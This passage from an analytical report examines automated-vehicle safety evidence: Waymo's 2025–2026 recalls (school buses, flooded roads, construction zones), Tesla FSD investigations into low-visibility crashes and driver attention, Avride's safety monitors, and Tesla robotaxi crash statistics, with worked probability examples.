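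Waymo's published approach already includes slowing down for hidden pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues cite limiting speed where the car's view is blocked as an example of how to reduce behavioural hazards, and they treat conflict avoidance as a separate skill from collision avoidance. The comparison at 17 mph tests only collision avoidance. Waymo could test both skills by starting the simulation at the school's stop sign and using its model of a careful human driver to set the speed for passing the queue.

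## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Recalls provide much of the public evidence about Waymo cars that break the law or endanger people without hurting anyone. Because Waymo owns all the affected cars, it can carry out a recall without a workshop, by changing the software or restricting where the cars may drive, and it files a report with NHTSA. It filed reports on school buses in December 2025, flooded roads in May 2026 and freeway construction zones in June, and two more in November. Since Waymo writes these reports itself, evidence from school districts and investigators is a useful check on them.

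### An update that made cars drive past school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

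Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend to do. It also has features that keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new prediction method. When a car with this release yielded to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the path. Earlier releases had included the priority-vehicle features without causing this behaviour.

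Suppose the software moves the car whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that a bus is waiting to get past. For a bus that is unloading children, the old method gives 30% and the new one 60%. The new method may still be more accurate across all vehicles, so a test of prediction alone could show an improvement, while a test of the whole car in front of a stopped bus would show a regression (behaviour made worse by an update). This resembles the negative flips that retraining causes in image classifiers, although here the change in one component did harm only through a rule in another. The report doesn't explain why Waymo's pre-release tests missed the problem.

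| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known violation from this cause, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers study a rise in violations and identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
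| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

A media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta prompted NHTSA's evaluation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

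Waymo deployed the software broadly four weeks after releasing it, but a gradual rollout is weak protection against rare errors. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known violation and the end of the repair, or one citation per 1.3 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had used the new software for the first four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles and had a 74% chance of receiving no citation.

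The fix reordered the software's priorities so that a car should stay still for a school bus with active signals, even if the car appears to be blocking another vehicle. This is more robust than adjusting the prediction, since it should work even when the prediction is wrong. It still depends on the software recognising that the signals are active.

### The joint test in Austin

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it can count violations without relying on Waymo. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, cites 19 incidents that the district had documented. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

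The district told Waymo that five violations had occurred after 5 November, when the company wrote that its software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the updates until 17 November, which makes those violations weaker evidence against the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. When Waymo announced the recall, it called its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service during those hours, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

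In early December, Waymo and the school district tested the software together in the district's parking lot. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that two or three more violations occurred after the test. By mid-January, the total number of violations was 24.

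Four hours in a parking lot was too short to rule out a rare failure. Suppose the cars approached a bus 100 times and the software failed in one approach in 200. The chance of seeing no failure would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. At that failure rate, a fleet that met 200 stopped buses a week would commit about one violation a week. A parking lot also lacks the side streets and oncoming traffic of a real bus stop.

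Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped at all before passing a bus. The recall report describes a different defect, in which cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on. A car that never slows has probably failed at an earlier stage, such as recognising the bus or its signals. The fix could therefore have corrected the reported defect without removing other causes of the same violation.

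Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 in about half a school year are equivalent to roughly 48 a year, or 0.7% of that total. If Waymo's cars did less than 0.7% of the driving near Austin's buses, they passed the buses illegally more often per mile than the average driver.

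### A wrong answer from remote assistance

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was picking up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo car, but nobody was hit.

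The car behaved well until it received the answer. It was stationary, and its software referred an uncertain case to a person instead of guessing. The person's wrong answer then removed that protection. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the question has a weakness because it combines two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is a school bus with its signals off.

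A wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car toward a child rather than keep it waiting until someone corrects the mistake. Waymo could accept a "Yes" from one worker but require a second worker or the car's own cameras to confirm a "No" before the car moves. However, as with the reviewers of weapon alerts, a second person who sees the same unclear image may repeat the first one's error.

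### Federal doubts about the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the software fix was adequate. According to the filing (RQ26006), as quoted in the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing. Opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

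Most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if it helped, because the later period is longer. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the repair was complete and 60 between then and the end of March 2026. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from the broad deployment in mid-September and 38 million in the 19 weeks after the repair. The rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.6 incidents per million miles, a poor improvement for a defect that the company reported as corrected.

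Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This could be true even if NHTSA is right about the earlier months, because later software changes may have succeeded where the November fix failed. The period since March includes about five months of school. The absence of citations is reasonably good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but violations may go unrecorded in districts without them.

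The query was still open on 20 November. Its outcome will depend partly on how NHTSA treats incidents such as the one on 12 January, in which the car remained stopped for the bus until a person gave the wrong answer.

### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system.

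Slowing down makes sense when the software can't yet identify an object, such as something pale on the road that may be a plastic bag or a rock. It gives the sensors more time while the car can still stop. Water is harder because its depth may remain uncertain however long the sensors observe it. Unless the software has a rule to stop if the depth remains uncertain, the car still enters the water, only more slowly. Waymo says the defect is limited to faster roads but does not explain why. The software may have balanced the risk of entering the water against the risk of stopping in front of fast traffic.

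Waymo applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet on the day of the event. It narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by changing the maps and adding weather-related restrictions, so that cars would not use certain roads when flooding was likely. These restrictions required no improvement in the car's perception or decisions, so the company could introduce them within hours. They fail when the forecast or the map is wrong, or when something other than weather floods a road, such as a burst water main.

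Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Later that month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The interim restrictions had evidently not kept the cars out of all floods. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, described Waymo as still working on a technical fix after NHTSA opened its school bus query in November.

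### Thirteen entries into construction zones

Waymo's cars also drove into closed parts of freeways. The company describes 13 such instances in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

| Date | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2026 | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April 2026 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
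| 18 May 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |

After its cars entered closures in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. Highway authorities had planned those closures, so Waymo could use such plans to route cars around similar ones. That would not help a car already on the freeway when it came to a row of cones.

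Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The two are hard to separate. A planner typically gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Suppose the penalty is 10 for staying behind a sharply braking lorry and 20 for driving into a closed lane. If the software estimates only a 30% chance that the cones mark a closure, the expected penalty for crossing them is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the car leaves its lane. Better recognition that raised the estimate to 80% would raise the expected penalty to 16 and keep the car in its lane. Raising the closed-lane penalty to 50 without improving recognition would also keep it there, because the expected penalty would be 15.

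The June software update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which gives them more time to avoid a worker if the first two measures fail. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

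Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling in San Francisco in May when their Waymo car entered a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up as it passed construction signs and that police chased it before it left the freeway.

### One error, many cars

Thirteen entries into construction zones happened on only three days. Human drivers also make this mistake, but one driver's error is usually little help in predicting what the next driver will do. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, others that meet it are likely to mishandle it too, which engineers call correlated failure.

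Suppose seven cars approach the same closure one night, and each has a 1% chance of entering it. The expected number of entries is 0.07 whether the cars fail independently or together, but the pattern differs greatly:

| | Seven independent drivers | Seven cars that always respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one enters | 6.8% | 1% |
| Chance that all seven enter | 1 in 100 trillion | 1% |

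Real robotaxis fall between these extremes. They reach a closure at different times and in different traffic, and some may handle it correctly while others fail to recognise it. Waymo doesn't state how many cars passed the Bay Area closures correctly on 18 May, or whether all seven entries were at the same place.

Correlation also weakens statistical evidence. Seven cars that correctly pass the same closure provide little more evidence than one car, just as five images of the same pedestrian gave SMIRK's testers little more information than one image. A calculation that treats every encounter as independent will therefore overstate the evidence from a large fleet. The error is greatest when encounters are clustered, as they are during a road closure on one night or a storm over one city.

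Shared software also lets a company correct every car quickly. Waymo brought the June remedy to its whole fleet in less than two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. After a first failure, if the company detects the entry within minutes, it can route every other car away from that section of road before an engineer knows the cause.

### The San Francisco power cut

Cars can also fail together when an outside change affects them all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Head Topics reports that Waymo cars stalled at the dark signals and blocked streets, that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, and that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo shut down its service. Head Topics is an aggregator, so these details deserve some caution, although CBS News also mentions that robotaxis shut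 down during the outage.

For a single car, stopping at a junction it can't interpret is a reasonable minimal risk condition, but sixty-three stopped cars can together block the routes that fire engines need. A safety case that assesses the fallback one car at a time will miss this hazard.

Remote assistance can become a bottleneck in the same way. Suppose 20 workers can together answer 40 requests a minute, each taking 30 seconds per request. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, they have plenty of spare time. If a power failure darkens traffic signals and 800 cars ask for help at once, the last car waits 20 minutes and may then meet another dark signal at the next junction. Hiring enough workers for such a day would be expensive. Instead, the operator could let cars handle dark signals without help, by treating them as all-way stops as human drivers in California do, or take the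 cars off the road early when the power fails.

### Where each fault lay

The school bus recall, the wrong answer in January, the flooded road, the construction zones and the power cut involve five kinds of fault: recognition, prediction, priority between goals, remote help and operating limits. The kinds of fault assigned to the flooded road and the power cut are inferences from what the cars did.

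| Event | Where the main fault lay |
|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, which triggered a wrong priority between goals |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote help |
| Flooded road, San Antonio | Priority between goals |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | Recognition |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Recognition, priority between goals, or both |
| Power cut, San Francisco | Operating limits, and probably remote help |

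Operating limits were also a factor in San Antonio and Phoenix, because Waymo could have kept its cars off roads it had reason to expect would be flooded or closed.

Only the Phoenix entries were clearly failures to recognise what was on the road. A developer who tested only the detector, as the SMIRK team did for most of its limits, could have recorded San Antonio as a success because the car detected the water. Testers therefore have to score what the car does after detection. A school bus test should run until the bus retracts its stop arm, because a car that stops correctly can still fail by leaving before then.

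### The freeway recall of November 2026

The same hazard returned four months after the construction-zone remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo's filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

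On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, where they had been carrying passengers for only a year. The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and one that had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a spokesman calling the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway service in its other markets.

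Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. The recall for closed lanes had no final remedy, so the cars stayed off freeways. A Waymo spokesperson described both filings as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company does act on problems it finds, but repeated incidents after a remedy show that it has not validated its remedies well enough, at least for freeway closures.

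The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies says that an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The instruction to stop still applied while the officer was out of view, but the software did not keep the car waiting. Uber's car in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo finished installing a fix for hand signals on 6 November.

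California's ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before a car enters a closed lane, nobody is endangered, but Waymo must then estimate in simulation whether the car would have entered the lane.

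## Cars that rely on a human supervisor: Tesla and Avride

Waymo puts a specialist behind the wheel when it tests a correction, while privately owned Teslas always need someone there. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance, which means it steers and brakes but a human must supervise at all times. Tesla can therefore argue that FSD's perception doesn't have to be perfect, because the driver will correct its mistakes. That argument works only if drivers notice dangerous mistakes in time, so the safety case needs evidence about drivers as well as cameras.

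### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Low sun, fog and dust can hide the road from a camera, so Tesla added "degradation detection", software that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. It is a runtime monitor, like SMIRK's second network, with the human driver as the fallback.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002 to find out how well this software works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have FSD and counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost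 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* says that in the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a Model Y hit a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

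The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) asked why Tesla had filed some crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

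An alert just before impact helps little. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) toward a stationary vehicle hidden by glare. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 133 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach the other vehicle. With two seconds' warning, the car hits the vehicle at full speed unless the driver can steer around it.

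NHTSA does not give the intervals, but it asked Tesla for them in a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. In the letter, NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is not looking at the screen will miss a silent alert. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have wanted to annoy drivers less, since they soon ignore an alert that sounds in every patch of haze.

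The monitor also has to assess how well the cameras can see from the cameras' own images. Direct sun leaves an obvious white patch, but thin haze that hides a grey car 100 metres ahead can produce an image that looks much like an empty road. NHTSA asked how often the monitor had been right and wrong in testing, where Tesla had set the monitor's threshold, and how many of the monitor's training images showed fog, glare or dust.

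Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in October, when Digital Trends (2026) reviewed it. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall, but the analysis can also end without one.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and LiDAR

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given two reasons for using only cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as claiming that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also argued that humans drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and an artificial neural network should be enough.

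The point about noise is serious. Radar may report a bridge over the road as a stationary object ahead, while the camera shows a clear lane. The software must then choose which sensor to rely on, and if it chooses wrongly, the car either brakes hard for no reason or hits something. Using only cameras avoids this conflict and costs less.

The comparison with human eyes is weaker, since people crash in fog too. Without adding a sensor, Tesla could make the car slow down in poor visibility, as careful drivers do, or keep FSD from running. But NHTSA's letter lists a post in which Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and another in which Tesla said FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. The agency asked Tesla whether each was accurate.

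Radar's main advantage is that it fails for different reasons than a camera does. Suppose that in thick haze a camera misses one stopped car in 10 and a radar misses one in 20. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same car one time in 200. A car that braked whenever either sensor reported an obstacle would also brake for both sensors' false alarms, so the designer would have to give up some of that gain to reduce them. Jalopnik claims that low visibility has little effect on radar or LiDAR. This is truer of radar than of LiDAR, because fog and dust also scatter LiDAR's laser light.

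Tesla later claimed that another solution, "direct photon-counting", had eliminated the loss of performance in glare. It made the claim on an April 2025 earnings call, which NHTSA cites in its document closing the preliminary phase of the investigation (2026). The method appears to use the sensor's raw readings before ordinary image processing discards detail. That could help with glare, but no processing can recover light that fog has kept from reaching the camera. NHTSA asked Tesla for its test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

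Tesla may already have the best evidence on this question. In the first phase of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and to all nine crashes. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, adds that Musk once conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said no good enough radar was available.

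In glare, fog and dust, the case for adding radar is stronger than the case for relying on cameras alone, because cameras, FSD's only sensors, fail in those conditions. But extra sensors don't guarantee safety. Uber's car in Tempe had a LiDAR and eight radars, and its software misused what they detected.

### Attention warnings and the 2023 recall

A supervisor who watches the road can compensate for a poor warning system, and regulators have questioned since 2021 whether Tesla's drivers do. In August of that year, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 cases in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's simpler driver assistance system, had hit stopped emergency vehicles or otherwise crashed at emergency scenes. Most such scenes have flashing lights, flares or cones, which an attentive driver can see from far away.

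Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023) reports that, by 2022, NHTSA had found no sign of driver engagement and no visual or audible alert in nine of 11 cars until the last minute before the collision. Four cars gave no alert at all during that final use of Autopilot. If the cars' monitoring had tested attention well, it should have alerted drivers who were about to hit a fire engine.

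In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and could suspend Autosteer, the steering feature, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. According to Digital Trends, the agency cited crashes in cars that already had the update and its own tests of updated cars. Such crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but determining whether it made crashes rarer would require the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update.

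Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that follows the face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. A driver facing low sun is likely to put on sunglasses, so the monitoring can stop in the same glare that blinds the car's cameras. In July 2026, someone in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses apparently asleep at about 100 km/h, with two children in the car.

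Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into four lanes of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, that were closed off with flares and cones. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active, and the driver has a reason to blame the car. If the car's data support him, the crash could be important evidence on both perception and attention, and investigators will have to explain why FSD drove through the cones and why the monitoring let him sleep.

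Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that a Tesla crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. Tesla's crash data list the car's driver assistance as engaged, but the company redacted the details that might explain why the car left its lane.

### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

People who watch a machine that almost always works tend to stop watching closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Looking away usually has no consequence, and each uneventful hour makes it seem safer. In an extreme example, Uber's operator in Tempe looked down toward her phone for a third of the drive.

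Driver complacency can cancel out improvements in the system. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and an alert driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. The result is one crash per million miles. An update then cuts mistakes to one every 10,000 miles. If drivers relax and now fail to correct one in 50, there is one crash every 500,000 miles, twice the earlier rate.

The driver and the software are also likely to fail at the same time, because glare that dazzles a camera often dazzles a person, and fog hides a stopped lorry from both. The example above therefore understates the risk in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

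Tesla's statistics suggest that this has not made its drivers less safe overall. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* summarises the October 2026 figures for North America, which cover 9.48 billion miles over twelve months. The figures count a collision as major if it set off an airbag or another restraint.

| Driving mode | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6.0 million |
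| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.0 million |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 0.66 million |

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts against FSD if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. Tesla also counts crashes regardless of fault. Both rules make the figures more credible. But if a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, in a situation that FSD created, the crash is still counted under manual driving.

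The US average includes old cars, and Tesla acknowledges that unreported crashes and differences between data sources could bias it in either direction. The comparison with hand-driven Teslas is better, but drivers choose when to use FSD. If they turn it on for an easy motorway and off for a snowy street, FSD will look safer than it is. Tesla could correct for this by comparing the two modes on the same roads in the same weather.

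However these figures are corrected, they measure the driver and the software together. One crash in six million miles could mean that FSD rarely makes a dangerous mistake, or that drivers catch thousands of them. The data Tesla submitted in Europe have the same limit. Tesla's *Article 39* reports over 230,000 tests of single road elements, such as crosswalks and traffic lights, in six cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. That pass rate allows up to about 2,300 failed tests, which is acceptable with an alert driver but might not be without one.

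Drivers miss other mistakes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In many of these cases the driver could clearly see the red light, so the weakness was the driver's attention or reaction time.

### Avride's safety monitors

Complacency may affect people whose job is to watch the car, as well as customers, who have other things to do in it. Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, puts a safety monitor in its cars. NHTSA is investigating 16 crashes of Avride cars in Austin and Dallas, all of which happened while the automated driving system (ADS) was in use under human supervision. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one crash account mentions a monitor trying to intervene.

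The monitor had little chance of preventing some of these crashes, because another driver turned into the taxi. Others involved ordinary obstacles. One car hit a dumpster, and another merged into a van while steering around a truck. In December 2025, an Avride car in Dallas hit the open door of a parked truck, and someone suffered a minor injury.

One attempt in 16 crashes doesn't show how often monitors succeed, because when a monitor brakes in time, there is no crash and usually no report. To judge the monitors, NHTSA would need the number of times they took over and an estimate, probably from simulation, of how many of those takeovers prevented a crash.

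The crashes show how supervision fails in ordinary manoeuvres. Until the last second, a car that will pass a parked truck with half a metre to spare looks much like one that will clip the truck's door. Testing would be impossible if monitors took over at every narrow gap, so they learn to trust the car in situations where a small error causes a collision.

### Tesla's robotaxis without a supervisor

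Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with employees riding along as safety monitors. Since 22 January 2026, some cars have carried passengers with no employee on board. Tesla's safety report covers those unsupervised miles up to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the mileage for six cities, which totals 3,112,541 miles, two-thirds of them in Austin.

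The report compares Tesla's crash count with the number Tesla estimates human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The last column gives the chance that a fleet no safer than those humans would have a perfect record.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Tesla | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% |
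| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

With no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, the rule of three used for Waymo gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 ÷ 3.11, or 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. That is encouraging, since it is about a third of Tesla's human benchmark of 2.9, but a fleet that averaged one injury crash every 1.1 million miles could also have had none over this distance. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is almost no evidence because the expected number was so low.

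Tesla's count of zero injury crashes also depends on its rule of including an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla mentions one crash it left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and an occupant went to hospital. The robotaxi could hardly have prevented this, but Waymo's data hub would count it because the hub includes crashes regardless of fault. Counting it would raise the upper bound to 4.74 ÷ 3.11, or about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles.

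The comparison with human drivers is fair only if Tesla filtered human drivers' crashes the same way it filtered its own cars' crashes. If the benchmark includes crashes in which someone else made first contact, it is too high. But even if it were halved to 4.6 crashes, the chance of seeing zero crashes would be only 1%, so a moderate mismatch would not change the conclusion.

Tesla's record is compatible with its cars being safer than Waymo's, equally safe or less safe. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about 2.1 such crashes over this distance, and would have one or none 38% of the time.

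Tesla also chose the period and places its report covers. CBS News reported 14 crashes of Tesla's Austin robotaxis by February 2026 (*Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*), including two with minor injuries in July and October 2025. Both injuries happened before the starting date of Tesla's report, when monitors were still on board. Tesla's report omits the San Francisco Bay Area because the law there requires a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Separating supervised miles from unsupervised ones is reasonable, but the earlier crashes are still evidence about the perception system carried over to the unsupervised cars.

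Of the 3.11 million miles, cars drove 862,000 at night and 113,000, or under 4%, in rain. Neither account of the report gives a figure for glare, fog or dust, the conditions in which NHTSA suspects that Tesla's cameras fail. When the cameras are impaired and there is no driver in the car to warn, the car itself has to slow down or stop. A log of how often and how soon cars did this would be more informative than the overall mileage.

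Outsiders have also had trouble learning how Tesla's robotaxis crash. Electrek reported that Tesla at one time redacted all its crash narratives in NHTSA's public database as possibly confidential, while Waymo and Zoox described theirs in full. Narratives of the Austin crashes up to March 2026 have since appeared, and EVwire has collected them. In one, from September 2025, a robotaxi carrying a passenger and a safety monitor turned left into a parking lot at 6 mph and hit a metal chain across the entrance. In another, a car reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle and hit a robotaxi that had slowed and steered away. The database's summary columns would list both as low-speed crashes, but only the first suggests a failure of perception.

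Tesla's newer mileage claim is harder to use. On 2 December 2026, the company announced ten million autonomous miles but did not say whether they included supervised miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla's live counter of unsupervised miles stood at 3.64 million on 25 October and had grown by about 75,000 miles a day over the previous week. Reaching ten million by 2 December would have required about 167,000 miles a day, so either the fleet more than doubled its daily mileage or the two totals count different miles.

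Besides its query into how Tesla certified the Cybercab, NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Injury statistics would not detect such speeding, because a robotaxi that speeds past a school without hitting anyone adds to the total of miles driven without an injury. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists three videos and no crashes. The agency has yet to decide whether to grant the petition, and three videos can't show how common the behaviour is. Tesla could find out from its own records by comparing each car's speed with the limit on every trip past a school.
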